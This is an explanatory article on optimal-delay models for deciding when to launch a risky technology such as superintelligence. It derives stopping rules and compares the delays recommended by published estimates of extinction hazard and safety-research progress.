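# How long to delay a risky technological transition: optimal-delay models run on published parameter sets

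## What is being decided, and which numbers does the decision need?

Optimal-delay models are small mathematical models of when to introduce a technology that could cause a catastrophe but would remove other dangers if it worked. Most of the literature is about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in practically every field. A society able to build such a system can launch it now and accept the current risk of disaster, or wait while researchers make it safer and meanwhile go on living with disease, war, engineered pathogens and whatever else the system might have prevented. The same structure fits a geoengineering project that could end the danger from climate change but could cause another disaster if engineers botched it.

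The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares the choice to that of a patient with severe heart disease. Without an operation, the patient runs a small risk of a fatal cardiac event every day, and this risk accumulates. Surgery carries a much larger risk on a single day, but success brings many more years of life. A more skilful surgeon may become available next year, but the patient may not live that long. Bostrom prefers this comparison to the common one with Russian roulette, in which a person who declines to play is perfectly safe. However, the surgical comparison depends on the untreated condition being fatal. That is true of every living person, but it is much less clear that it is true of humanity as a whole on any timescale relevant to the decision. Much of the disagreement about delay comes from this difference.

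### State risk and transition risk

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom distinguished two kinds of risk that delay affects in opposite ways. A state risk comes from remaining in a vulnerable condition, and it grows with the time spent there. *State vs. step risk*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, gives the example of an asteroid: without efforts to deflect it, a collision by 2030 is more likely than a collision by 2029. A step risk comes from moving into a new condition. People incur it once, during the transition, and it generally does not depend on how long the transition takes. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) uses the more descriptive name "transition risk" for step risk.

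*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) applies the distinction to superintelligence. Delaying the launch lowers the transition risk by giving researchers more time to work on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the aims its designers intend. But state risk accumulates during the delay, and humanity has to face other dangerous technologies, such as advanced synthetic biology, without an aligned superintelligence to help. Strictly speaking, those are further transitions, but a simple model has to include them in the yearly risk of waiting.

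Delay can help only if something happens in the meantime to make a later launch safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, consider a world in which each experiment with a new technology carries a fixed chance of catastrophe, no matter when it takes place. In that world, running the experiments earlier or later doesn't change the overall chance of catastrophe.

This framing simplifies the problem in two ways. First, it assumes a single moment of launch. Bostrom concedes that superintelligence may arrive gradually, through many deployments, but argues that the main considerations still apply. Second, it assumes that a successful transition ends the danger. McAleese defends this assumption for an aligned superintelligence, arguing that it would be powerful enough to prevent further catastrophes. Technologies like nuclear weapons, whose invention created a lasting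 danger that rises and falls with international politics, need a different model.

### Hazard, survival and half-life

A hazard rate is the chance of an event per unit of time, given that the event has not happened yet. Suppose that the chance of losing everything while waiting is 1% a year. If the hazard stays constant at a rate μ, the probability of getting through t years unharmed is

S(t) = e^(−μt).

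With μ = 0.01, the probability of survival is 90.5% after ten years, 61% after fifty and 37% after a hundred. Adding up the yearly risks would give zero after a hundred years. Addition is a good approximation for short waits, giving a ten-year risk of 10% instead of 9.5%, but it overstates the risk of long waits because each year's 1% applies only if no catastrophe has happened yet.

When the hazard changes from year to year, adding it up over the whole period gives the cumulative hazard, H. The probability of survival is then e^(−H), and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that if the hazard stays above some fixed positive level, however low, H grows without limit and the probability of survival falls towards zero. A long future is therefore possible only if the hazard eventually declines towards zero. On their account, freezing technology at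 its present level indefinitely would leave humanity exposed to the present hazard for as long as the freeze lasted.

Safety work calls for a similar piece of arithmetic. The simplest assumption is that each year of research removes the same proportion of the transition risk that remains. If the risk starts at r0 and falls continuously at a proportional rate λ, then after t years it is

r(t) = r0 × e^(−λt).

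Authors usually state progress as a yearly cut in risk, such as 10%, which one has to convert to a continuous rate, λ, before comparing it with a hazard rate. A cut of 10% leaves 90% of the risk after one year, so e^(−λ) = 0.9, and λ = −ln(0.9) = 0.105. The half-life, the time in which the risk halves, is ln 2 / λ = 0.693 / 0.105, or about 6.6 years.

| Yearly cut in transition risk | λ (per year) | Half-life |
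|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010 | 69 years |
| 10% | 0.105 | 6.6 years |
| 50% | 0.693 | 1 year |
| 90% | 2.303 | 3.6 months |

The conversion makes little difference unless progress is fast. A cut of 90% a year, for example, corresponds to a rate of 2.3, not 0.9.

The phrase "1% a year" is also ambiguous. McAleese uses it to mean a fall of one percentage point a year, so a 50% risk reaches zero after fifty years. If the risk instead fell by 1% of its current value each year, it would still be about 30% after fifty years.

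### Three inputs, two outputs

The basic model takes three numbers. The hazard of waiting, μ, is the chance, each year the launch is on hold, of losing what the decision-maker wants to preserve. The safety-progress rate, λ, is how fast research lowers the transition risk. The initial risk, r0, is the chance that a launch today would cause the catastrophe.

The initial risk, r0, differs from the number that forecasters usually publish. Ord estimates a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from AI (human extinction, or an equally permanent loss of humanity's potential) over this century. As McAleese notes, that estimate already allows for a serious effort to make AI safe, so entering 10% as r0 and then letting safety research reduce it further would count part of the same research twice. McAleese instead estimates the risk if superintelligence arrived immediately at 50%, and warns that this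 figure is very uncertain.

The model uses the three inputs to calculate two quantities. The optimal delay, t*, is the waiting time that gives the best chance of a safe transition; if it is zero, launching now is best. The stopping risk, r*, is the level of transition risk at which further waiting no longer improves that chance. The stopping risk is more practical for someone who can observe how safe the technology has become, because they can compare the current risk with r* instead of fixing a date in advance.

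In an invented example, the hazard of waiting is 1% a year, the initial transition risk is 20%, and safety work cuts the remaining transition risk by 10% a year. The chance of success is the probability of surviving the wait multiplied by the probability of surviving the launch. Launching today gives an 80% chance. After eight years, the chance of having survived the wait is 92% and the transition risk has fallen to just under 9%, so the overall chance is a little over 84%. After twenty years, the transition risk is only about 2.4%, but the chance of having survived the wait has fallen to about 82%, which brings the overall chance back to just below 80%. The best launch date is close to year eight because research removes less risk each year, from two percentage points in the first year to less than one in the tenth, while the hazard of waiting stays at 1%.

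### The hazard of waiting depends on whose loss counts

The value of μ depends partly on facts that better research could establish, but its definition also includes "what the decision-maker wants to preserve", and people want to preserve different things. An impersonal view counts everyone who might ever live, including people whose existence depends on what happens now. A person-affecting view, in the form relevant here, counts only people who already exist.

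On the impersonal view, humanity's survival matters most. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003) compares delay with extinction for a utilitarian who wants as many worthwhile lives as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of years or decades loses a minute fraction of what the future could hold, whereas extinction loses all of it. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would therefore justify a delay of more than 10 million years. Ordinary deaths during the wait are still bad on this view, but they do not lower the chance that humanity reaches its future. The hazard of waiting is therefore the yearly chance of extinction, or of an equally permanent collapse, from causes other than the technology.

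Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that puts the natural part of that hazard below one in 870,000 a year, based on the record of large natural catastrophes and the survival of other mammal species. Ord's figure for all natural risks together is similar, at about one in 10,000 per century. The part that comes from human activity is surely larger, but nobody has a comparable record from which to estimate it. *Superintelligence* treated the state risks of a world without advanced AI as low compared with the transition risk of AI itself. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to the book, gives an objection from Kenzi Amodei. Astronomers can detect some 10^22 stars, and none shows any sign of a civilisation that has spread through space, so something must stop nearly all of them from producing one. If that obstacle still lies ahead of humanity, it is probably not a runaway AI,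 because an AI that spread through space would be as visible as its makers. The danger would then be something else, perhaps something that comes before AI. This is a long chain of inference, and the obstacle may well lie in the past, perhaps at the origin of life. Still, a reader who gives the argument some weight will raise μ considerably without any new data on wars or pandemics.

On the person-affecting view, the relevant hazard is much larger and much better documented, because it includes ordinary death. Bostrom (2016) observed in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that almost 1% of the human population dies each year, so even a modest change in the arrival date of superintelligence could matter a great deal to people now alive, provided that superintelligence would sharply reduce the death rate. The argument depends on that condition, because if a successful launch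 did nothing about ageing and disease, those deaths would happen either way and would not count against waiting.

Bostrom's 2026 paper gives a toll of 170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year, which is just under 0.8% of eight billion people. The same paper assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live, which implies a constant hazard of 1/40, or 2.5% a year. The two rates describe the same mortality but differ because today's population is fairly young. Few of its members will die this year, but the yearly toll among them will rise as they age. The 2.5% figure is more suitable for a model that applies a single constant hazard to the people now alive. It is over twenty thousand times the upper bound on natural extinction risk.

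### Why vary the inputs

A sensitivity analysis measures how much a model's output changes when its inputs change. The simplest form changes one input and holds the others fixed, while a fuller analysis changes several at once. This is useful when inputs are uncertain, and the inputs here are more uncertain than most. Ord explained why in an interview with Andy Fitch. Pinning down a probability of around one percent by experiment might take a thousand trials and ten or so occurrences, but the first existential catastrophe would end the trials. That leaves "evidential" probabilities, which are based on the best available evidence and a good deal of inductive reasoning, and careful people can arrive at very different ones.

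McAleese holds that an estimate within an order of magnitude is enough for comparing risks. That is true of some comparisons. If a year's delay removes one percentage point of AI risk and adds 0.0001 of a percentage point of natural risk, delay still reduces total risk even if either number is wrong by a factor of ten. But that precision may not be enough for choosing a date. Once human-made dangers or ordinary mortality are counted, the benefit and harm of delay may be much closer in size, and a tenfold error could then change the answer from launching today to waiting many years.

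Bostrom's 2026 paper includes a sensitivity analysis, a table of optimal delays for a range of initial risks and rates of safety progress, some of them deliberately extreme. Higher initial risk lengthens the optimal delay. The delay is longest at intermediate rates of safety progress, because very fast progress soon lowers the risk enough to launch, while very slow progress makes waiting achieve little. Faster research can therefore lengthen or shorten the best delay, depending on the starting point, and testing a single change from a single starting point could easily mislead. The table also keeps the hazard of waiting fixed at ordinary mortality, so a reader concerned with human extinction cannot take a delay from it.

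## When does waiting stop being worthwhile?

Trying a few launch dates shows that the best one in the earlier example is near year eight, but it does not explain why. The reason can be derived in a few lines from the basic model in the previous section, which Damon Binder set out in 2021 and Bostrom describes as minimalist.

### What the model assumes

A society can build a superintelligent system whenever it chooses, and an attempt always produces one. Until then, it faces a hazard of extinction, μ. A system built at time t is misaligned with probability r(t), in which case humanity goes extinct. Otherwise the system is aligned, and humanity secures a permanent win in which it achieves its full potential. The society aims only to maximize the probability of this win.

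The assumption that attempts always succeed has little effect on the decision. If an attempt works only one time in ten and otherwise nothing happens, the advantage of trying now over waiting is a tenth of what it would be if success were certain. It still has the same sign, so the decision is the same. This no longer holds if failed attempts are harmful, for example because they release a dangerous half-finished system.

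The all-or-nothing outcomes are a more serious simplification. The model leaves out s-risks, which are futures with so much suffering that they are worse than extinction. It treats every win as equally good. It also gives no weight to happiness or suffering before the launch, because Binder assumes they are negligible compared with the value of a win.

### The stopping rule

To win by launching at time t, the society has to survive the wait and then survive the launch. The probability of doing both is

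W(t) = e^(−μt) × (1 − r(t)).

The first factor falls as the wait gets longer, and the second rises as research makes the system safer. Differentiating gives

dW/dt = e^(−μt) × [−r′(t) − μ(1 − r(t))],

where r′(t) is the rate of change of the transition risk, which is negative while research is making progress. The term −r′(t) is the gain from waiting, the amount of transition risk that research removes per year. The term μ(1 − r(t)) is the loss. It is smaller than μ because extinction during the wait costs the society a win only if the launch would have succeeded. If the launch had a 50% chance of killing everyone anyway, only half of the hazard counts against waiting.

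The win probability stops rising when the gain equals the loss. Dividing both by 1 − r(t) gives the condition

−r′(t) / (1 − r(t)) = μ.

The left side is the proportional growth rate of the success probability. If the chance of a safe launch rises from 80% to 82% over a year, it has grown by 2.5%, so waiting that year was worthwhile if the hazard was below about 2.5%.

Bostrom summarises this condition by saying that the optimum comes when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard. This is correct if "safety" means the probability of success, but not if the rate of improvement is taken to be λ, the proportional rate at which the risk falls. If λ were constant at 10% a year and the hazard were 0.1%, the two rates would never be equal and the society would wait for ever.

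The condition also helps people who can't estimate the transition risk itself. The loss from waiting is at most μ, because the success probability is at most one. So if research reduces transition risk by more than μ per year, in absolute terms, waiting is better whatever the current level of risk.

### The stopping risk and the delay

Getting a date out of the rule requires an assumption about safety progress. With r(t) = r0 × e^(−λt), research removes λr(t) of risk per year. The gain equals the loss when λr = μ(1 − r), which gives the stopping risk

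r* = μ / (μ + λ).

The society should launch when the odds of catastrophe against success have fallen to μ/λ. A higher hazard justifies launching at greater risk, while faster research justifies waiting for a safer launch, because each extra year reduces the risk more.

The optimal delay is the time the risk takes to fall from r0 to r*. Setting r0 × e^(−λt*) equal to r* and solving for the delay gives

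t* = (1/λ) × ln[r0(1 + λ/μ)].

Since 1 + λ/μ equals 1/r*, the expression in square brackets is r0/r*, the ratio of the initial risk to the stopping risk. The logarithm appears because research divides the risk by the same factor in equal periods of time, so a hundredfold reduction takes twice as long as a tenfold one. The logarithm is multiplied by 1/λ, the time it takes the risk to fall to about 37% of its starting value.

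### A worked case

Binder's illustration uses a hazard of 0.1% a year and a safety-progress rate of 0.1, and McAleese estimates an initial risk of 50% for a superintelligence that arrived immediately. With these values, the stopping risk is 0.001/0.101, or 1.0%. The initial risk is 50.5 times as high, and dividing the natural logarithm of 50.5, which is 3.92, by the safety-progress rate gives a delay of 39.2 years. Over that time the risk halves about 5.7 times, and each halving takes 6.9 years.

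The table gives the gain and loss from waiting, in percentage points per year, for a society that has survived to the year shown.

| Year | Transition risk | Gain from waiting | Loss from waiting | Win probability if launched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.0 | 0.050 | 50.0% |
| 10 | 18.4% | 1.84 | 0.082 | 80.8% |
| 20 | 6.8% | 0.68 | 0.093 | 91.4% |
| 39 | 1.0% | 0.101 | 0.099 | 95.2% |
| 60 | 0.12% | 0.012 | 0.100 | 94.1% |
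| 100 | 0.002% | 0.0002 | 0.100 | 90.5% |

At year 10, the gain from waiting is more than twenty times the loss. By year 39 the two are almost equal, and the loss overtakes the gain about eleven weeks later. At year 60, waiting removes 0.012 percentage points of transition risk per year, and the loss is 0.1 points, about eight times as much. Waiting stops being worthwhile because the gain falls by a factor of ten every 23 years, while the loss hardly changes after the first decade.

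The best plan, which is to wait 39 years before launching, still has a 4.8% chance of failure. Extinction during the wait accounts for 3.8 percentage points of that, and the launch accounts for about one. The early years of waiting reduce the launch risk by many times more than the extinction risk they add. Launching today would avoid the 3.8 points but carry a 50% chance of disaster.

### What the initial risk changes

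The initial risk, r0, affects the delay but not the stopping risk. At any moment, the choice between launching and waiting depends on the system's current risk, how quickly that risk is falling and how large the hazard is, not on how risky the system used to be.

Waiting is worthwhile only if the initial risk, r0, is greater than the stopping risk, r*. If the initial risk were 25% instead of 50%, the society would launch one half-life sooner, after 32.3 years. With an initial risk of 5% it would wait 16.2 years, and with 1% about five weeks. At 0.9%, which is below the stopping risk, the formula gives a negative delay, so the society should launch now.

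This makes the rule easy to update. Suppose the society has waited 20 years and expects the risk to be down to 6.8%, but new tests put it at 20%. The remaining wait rises from 19 years to 30, while the stopping risk stays at 1%. But in practice, such a surprise would also be evidence that research is slower than people had thought, so λ should be lowered, which would raise the stopping risk.

### What if failure is not extinction, or the waiting years count?

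The formulas show how much the all-or-nothing outcomes matter. If a failed launch were as bad as a win is good, which is one way to include s-risks, each percentage point of transition risk would reduce expected value by twice as much. The stopping risk would then halve to 0.5%, and the delay would grow by one half-life, to 46.2 years. If a failed launch left humanity with half the value of a win, the stopping risk would be 2.0% and the society would launch after 32.3 years. These changes are modest given how different the assumptions are.

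The assumption that a win is permanent affects the best launch date even less. If success secured the future only nine times out of ten, the win probability for every launch date would be multiplied by 0.9, so the best date would not change.

Bostrom drops the assumption that nothing before the launch has value. His model maximises the expected remaining life-years of people alive today, including the years they live while waiting. With m0 for the yearly death rate before a successful launch and m1 for the rate afterwards, his optimal delay is

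t* = (1/λ) × ln[r0(m0 + λ) / (m0 − m1)].

If m1 is zero, this reduces to Binder's formula with m0 as the hazard. In Bostrom's main case, life expectancy is 40 years without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it. If risk falls by 10% a year and starts high enough for some delay to be worthwhile, counting the years before launch lengthens the optimal delay by only about three months.

Ignoring the waiting years is safe only when life after a successful launch would be far longer or better than life now. Bostrom also considers a case, outside the timing model, in which success raises life expectancy only from 40 years to 60. Putting those numbers into the formula makes m0 − m1 a third of m0. The stopping risk is then a third of what Binder's formula would give, and the delay is more than ten years longer.

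### Should a society always launch eventually?

Binder also concludes that if the hazard never falls below some fixed positive level, the society should eventually launch, regardless of how dangerous the system is or how fast safety research proceeds. Without a launch, extinction is certain in the long run, so even a small chance of success is better.

The same reasoning puts a ceiling on the wait. If the hazard is always at least μ_min, launching at time t cannot win with a probability above e^(−μ_min × t), even if the system has become perfectly safe. Launching today wins with probability 1 − r0. Waiting can therefore be worthwhile only up to

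t = (1/μ_min) × ln[1/(1 − r0)].

In the worked case this is 693 years. With an initial risk of 99%, it is about 4,600 years.

The conclusion follows from the assumptions but is only as plausible as they are. Consider a system with a 99% chance of killing everyone and no prospect of getting safer. Under the model, the best choice is to launch it immediately, since waiting can only reduce the remaining 1% chance of a win. Yet at a hazard of 0.1% a year, a society that never launches would last another thousand years on average. If those years have value, the gamble is worth taking only if a win is worth more than 100,000 years of civilisation as it is now. Someone thinking about billions of years of future lives may well accept that, but most people would not, and the model contains no argument that they should.

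The hazard may also keep falling. Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect the present hazard to persist in a society that freezes its technology, but they describe how growth could lower it. As a society gets richer, extra consumption matters less to it and survival matters more, so it is willing to give up more consumption for safety. The hazard could rise for a time before falling towards zero.

If the hazard fell fast enough, Binder's conclusion would no longer hold. For example, if the hazard in the worked case started at 0.1% a year and halved every five years, the cumulative hazard over all future time would be only about 0.7%. The loss from waiting would shrink faster than the gain, so waiting a little longer would always be worthwhile, and there would be no best launch date.

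Natural disasters such as asteroid impacts presumably keep the hazard from reaching zero, but they give little reason to hurry. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an upper bound on natural risk of one in 870,000 a year. At that rate, the ceiling on the delay for an initial risk of 50% is around 600,000 years. The ceiling therefore matters in practice only if human-made dangers persist too.

### Why the rule can say "launch" too early

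The stopping rule compares launching now with launching a moment later. Binder warns that this makes it a local condition, so it doesn't account for the possibility that the win probability may fall for a while and then rise above its earlier level.

In the basic model, once waiting stops being worthwhile, it never becomes worthwhile again, because the gain from waiting falls steadily while the loss slowly rises. This can change if the hazard changes. Suppose the transition risk is 20% and λ is 0.1, but a political crisis has raised the hazard to 3% a year for the next three years, after which it will return to 0.1%. Waiting now gains 2.0 percentage points a year and loses 2.4, so under the rule, the society should launch at once, with an 80% chance of a win. If it waits, its win probability falls to 78% by the end of the crisis, but then rises to 88% for a launch after about 30 years. A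 stall in safety research followed by a breakthrough could have the same effect.

Mathematicians call this problem optimal stopping. A textbook chapter, *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, gives an example in which the payoffs for stopping at three successive stages are 1, 0 and 2. Someone who looks only one stage ahead sees a drop from 1 to 0 and stops, missing the 2. The chapter explains that looking only one stage ahead is reliable when it favours continuing, since at least one way of continuing is then as good as stopping, but less reliable when it favours stopping, because the payoff may be higher beyond the next stage.

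The continuous-time version of this rule comes from Ross's *Infinitesimal Look-Ahead Stopping Rules* (1969). Ross proved that, under some technical conditions, the rule is optimal if the process can never leave the set of states in which the rule favours stopping. The basic model meets this requirement because once the rule favours stopping, it never favours waiting again. In the crisis example, the rule favours waiting again after three years, so the requirement is not met. The solution is to compare launching now with launching at every later date, which is easy when the whole path of risks is known in advance.

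That comparison should also include never launching. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* gives another example, in which the payoff for stopping falls from 1 to 1/2 to 1/3 and so on, but never stopping has a payoff of 2. Comparing only the stopping dates would not reveal that never stopping is best. This problem doesn't arise in Binder's model, because never launching has no value there. It would arise for someone who thinks that humanity could survive indefinitely without superintelligence and that such a future would be good.

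### When the danger comes from the AI that already exists

In the basic model, the hazard of waiting is unrelated to the technology on hold. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, instead models a laboratory that develops AI over many months, with some danger at every step. Pausing stops the danger of building stronger systems, but the current system stays in operation and could still cause a catastrophe.

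Gan values a short pause, per month, at

mA − w,

where A is the cumulative hazard still to come from further development, m is the proportion of it that a month of safety research removes, and w is the monthly hazard from the system already running. Gan presents this as a version of the condition in Binder and Bostrom. When the risks are small, it is almost the same as comparing λr with μ.

The benefit of waiting follows a different pattern over time in Gan's main scenario, which uses judgements from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, including a 75% chance of catastrophe over 18 months of development at full speed. A month's pause at the start, with the usual share of computing power going to safety research, cuts the cumulative hazard by about 0.117. The benefit of a pause shrinks as development proceeds and turns negative at month 15.9. By then the system in operation is so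 dangerous that running it during a pause adds more risk than the research removes, and little development remains for the research to make safer. Binder's society stops waiting because its system has become safe enough, but in Gan's scenario a pause can stop helping while the danger is near its peak, so the point where waiting no longer helps is not always the point where launching is safe.

### When different actors have different stopping risks

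The model has a single decision-maker who wants humanity to survive. Binder points out that most real actors care more about their own survival, or that of their ideals or descendants, and therefore face a higher hazard. With λ at 0.1, a government that sees a 1% chance each year of being destroyed in a war has a stopping risk of 9.1%. From an initial risk of 50%, it would launch after 17 years instead of 39. If the hazard to humanity as a whole is still 0.1%, the early launch lowers humanity's chance of a win from 95% to 89%.

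Binder infers that publishing safety research could sometimes increase the danger. If a new technique cut the transition risk from 15% to 5%, the government would find the system safe enough to launch, although humanity would do better to wait until the risk fell to 1%.

Publication makes things worse only if the government would otherwise not have launched first. On its own, the government would have continued its research and launched in about five years at a risk of 9.1%, so a launch now at 5% is an improvement. But a more patient developer, for example, might have kept the technique private, reached a risk of 1% and launched before the government was ready.

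## What delay does each published set of numbers recommend?

Few authors have published both a hazard of waiting and a rate of safety progress, which together determine the stopping risk. Binder gives two such pairs, one for humanity and one for a government that cares about its own survival. Bostrom combines ordinary mortality with a range of progress rates, and Gan fits both numbers to a scenario from the AI Futures Project. All of these numbers are run through the same basic model rather than each author's own, so any difference in the answers comes from the inputs.

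Only Gan's scenario includes an initial risk, 75%, so the table starts every set from the same three values, which cover most published opinion. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10%, and Samotsvety Forecasting's 25% estimate for a takeover by misaligned AI before 2100. Like Ord's 10%, these forecasts presumably account for some future safety work, so the risk of launching today could be higher.

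| Source of the numbers | Loss that counts against waiting | Hazard of waiting, μ (per year) | Safety progress, λ (per year) | Stopping risk | Delay from 10% | Delay from 50% | Delay from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binder, for humanity | Human extinction | 0.1% | 0.100 | 1.0% | 23 years | 39 years | 45 years |
| Binder, for a government | The government's own destruction | 1% | 0.100 | 9.1% | 1 year | 17 years | 23 years |
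| Bostrom, with 10% yearly progress | Death of a person now alive | 2.5% | 0.105 | 19.2% | None | 9.1 years | 14.7 years |
| Gan | Loss of control over the AI already running | 2.8% | 1.033 | 2.7% | 1.3 years | 2.8 years | 3.4 years |

From an initial risk of 50%, the recommended wait ranges from under three years to 39 years. The shortest wait comes from Gan's numbers. Gan's hazard is almost equal to Bostrom's, but Gan's safety research works about ten times as fast, so it is worth waiting for a much safer launch, and this still takes only a third as long as the wait under Bostrom's numbers. From an initial risk of 10%, the order reverses. The best choice is to launch immediately under Bostrom's numbers and to wait about 15 months under Gan's.

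The sets also differ in how much waiting helps. If a launch today carries a 50% risk, the best delay raises the chance of success from 50% to 95% on Binder's numbers for humanity, 90% on Gan's, 77% on Binder's numbers for a government, and 64% on Bostrom's. In Bostrom's case, success means that a given person alive today survives both the wait and the launch.

### Extinction from causes other than AI

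For humanity, Binder assumes an extinction hazard of 0.1% a year, which amounts to a 9.5% chance of extinction over a century, and a 10% yearly fall in transition risk. These are round numbers chosen to give a feel for the formula, and Binder calls any such estimate very speculative. Binder also enters the 10% fall as λ = 0.1 without converting it to 0.105. The conversion would shorten the delay for an initial risk of 50% by a year and a half, to 37.7 years.

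Several people have estimated the extinction hazard more carefully, though mostly for other purposes. Ord's book gives his personal estimates of the chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years. Apart from the one in ten for AI, he gives 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, and 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics. He also gives 1 in 50 for other human-made risks, such as nanotechnology and dystopian regimes, and 1 in 30 for unforeseen human-made risks. These last two categories, which cover speculative or unknown dangers, make up nearly 60% of the non-AI risk.

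Ord puts the total risk at one in six, including one in ten from AI. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, subtracts the AI risk and converts the remaining one in fifteen to 0.08% a year. This conversion treats Ord's figures as forecasts of extinction by 2100, but they cover a full hundred years and also include a permanent collapse or dystopia that people survive. Spreading one in fifteen over a hundred years gives 0.07% a year, while combining Ord's separate non-AI entries gives 0.09%.

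These differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates. Ord warns that each entry could easily be three times higher or lower. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, a commentary on the table, calls even that range surprisingly precise and suggests that uncertainty spanning orders of magnitude may still be appropriate. With a 50% initial risk and Binder's rate of progress, the delay would be 31 years if the whole non-AI hazard were three times higher than 0.08%, and 52 years if it were three times lower.

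The other main source is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts, and 80 experts. They made forecasts, debated them in teams and revised them. According to the organisers' summary, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median superforecaster gave a 1% chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median domain expert gave 6%. Rose Hadshar, writing with the Institute, reports medians of 0.38% and 3% for extinction caused by AI. Subtracting these leaves about 0.6% for superforecasters and 3% for experts, or 0.008% and 0.04% a year.

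Neither subtraction is entirely sound. The experts' calculation mixes two groups, since the 3% comes only from AI specialists and the 6% from experts in all the tournament's subjects. For superforecasters, the result depends on the method. Their medians are 0.074% for nuclear war, 0.01% for engineered pathogens, 0.0018% for natural pathogens and 0.0043% for other natural causes. These add up to only 0.09%, a seventh of what subtraction leaves. The totals can differ because the organisers asked about total risk in a separate question, and the medians for each cause need not sum to the median for total risk. Some forecasters may also have allowed for dangers outside the list, as Ord did.

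It is also unclear how much weight the tournament deserves. Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, so the organisers rewarded participants for predicting what other participants would say. Superforecasters did better at this, but that may not reflect better judgement. Hadshar points out that their advantage came from predicting one another, and that they are a fairly small social group who often discuss forecasts together. There is also little evidence that skill at short-range forecasting carries over to questions about the end of the century. Clancy nevertheless treats the tournament as the best evidence available and puts the burden of proof on anyone who prefers other numbers.

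Clancy wanted to know whether faster science is worthwhile if it also helps people engineer pandemics. This required an estimate of the yearly extinction hazard from engineered pathogens alone, which the tournament did not provide directly. Clancy first raised the forecasts to allow for the chance that transformative AI, or some other upheaval, would arrive before a pandemic could. Clancy then found yearly pandemic rates that matched the forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100, and used a follow-up survey on how deadly such pandemics might be. The resulting hazard, starting in the late 2030s, is about 0.0002% a year using the superforecasters' answers and 0.0228% using the experts'. The experts' figure is more than a hundred times higher, but only 14 biosecurity experts took part.

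An older survey gives a higher hazard than any of these. Participants at a 2008 conference of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford, gave a median of 19% for human extinction by 2100, including five percentage points from AI. The charity evaluator GiveWell used these figures in a model close to Binder's, which calculates how much AI's earlier arrival would have to increase AI risk to cancel the benefit of fewer years exposed to other dangers. Over the period GiveWell used, 2015 to 2100, the non-AI risk comes to about 0.19% a year.

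None of these sources gives a matching rate of safety progress, so the next table uses Binder's λ of 0.1 throughout.

| Estimate of the non-AI extinction hazard | Hazard per year | Stopping risk | Delay from 10% | Delay from 50% | Delay from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference survey, used by GiveWell | 0.19% | 1.9% | 17 years | 33 years | 39 years |
| Binder's assumption | 0.1% | 1.0% | 23 years | 39 years | 45 years |
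| Ord, as converted by Clancy | 0.08% | 0.8% | 25 years | 41 years | 47 years |
| Tournament experts, total less AI | 0.04% | 0.4% | 32 years | 48 years | 54 years |
| Tournament experts, engineered pathogens only | 0.0228% | 0.23% | 38 years | 54 years | 60 years |
| Superforecasters, total less AI | 0.008% | 0.08% | 48 years | 64 years | 70 years |
| Superforecasters, named causes only | 0.00116% | 0.012% | 68 years | 84 years | 90 years |
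| Superforecasters, engineered pathogens only | 0.0002% | 0.002% | 85 years | 101 years | 107 years |

Binder's 0.1% hazard is close to Ord's judgement but more than ten times what the superforecasters' answers imply. If the superforecasters are right, Binder's 39-year delay is too short. The rows for engineered pathogens leave out every other danger, so they give a lower limit on the hazard and an upper limit on the delay.

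There are two reasons to think the tournament's figures are too low for this purpose. First, the hazard of waiting is the danger in a world that still lacks superintelligence, but the forecasters were predicting the world they expected. Someone who expects AI to end engineered pandemics by 2060 will give a low figure for pandemics by 2100, even if each year before 2060 is quite dangerous. Clancy's first adjustment corrects for this, but the simple subtractions do not. Second, the participants last revised their forecasts four years ago, in October 2022, and Clancy expects advances in AI to remove some of the skill barriers that have made biological weapons hard to build.

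### A government's own survival

Binder also assumes a hazard of about 1% a year for a self-interested government. Binder thinks a country under threat of nuclear war might face a hazard near that level even in relatively peaceful times.

Superforecasters in the tournament gave a 4% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, according to Hadshar. That is about 0.05% a year, a twentieth of Binder's 1%. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because a smaller war or a coup could destroy one government without causing a catastrophe on that scale. Still, 1% looks high for nuclear war alone and is easier to defend as the total risk from everything that could end a particular government.

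The higher hazard shortens the delay by a larger proportion when the technology is already fairly safe. If the initial risk is 90%, the delay falls by about half, from 45 years to 23. If the initial risk is 10%, it falls from 23 years to just under one, because the government stops waiting once the risk reaches 9.1%. Revising the estimate of initial risk from 10% to 9% would therefore lead the government to launch immediately, but would shorten humanity's best delay by only about a year.

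### Deaths among people now alive

Of the hazards compared, only Bostrom's rests on extensive data. It is based on 40 years of remaining life, the rounded difference between global life expectancy at birth (roughly 73 years) and the median age (a little over 30).

The progress rates have no such basis. Bostrom lists six, from a "glacial" 0.1% a year to an "ultra-fast" 99%. They show how the recommended delay varies with the rate and are not estimates of how fast safety research will progress. The table gives the basic model's results for all six. Bostrom's own model, which also counts the years of waiting, gives similar delays at moderate and fast rates.

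| Yearly cut in transition risk | Stopping risk | Delay from 10% | Delay from 50% | Delay from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 96% | None | None | None |
| 1% | 71% | None | None | 23 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 9.1 years | 14.7 years |
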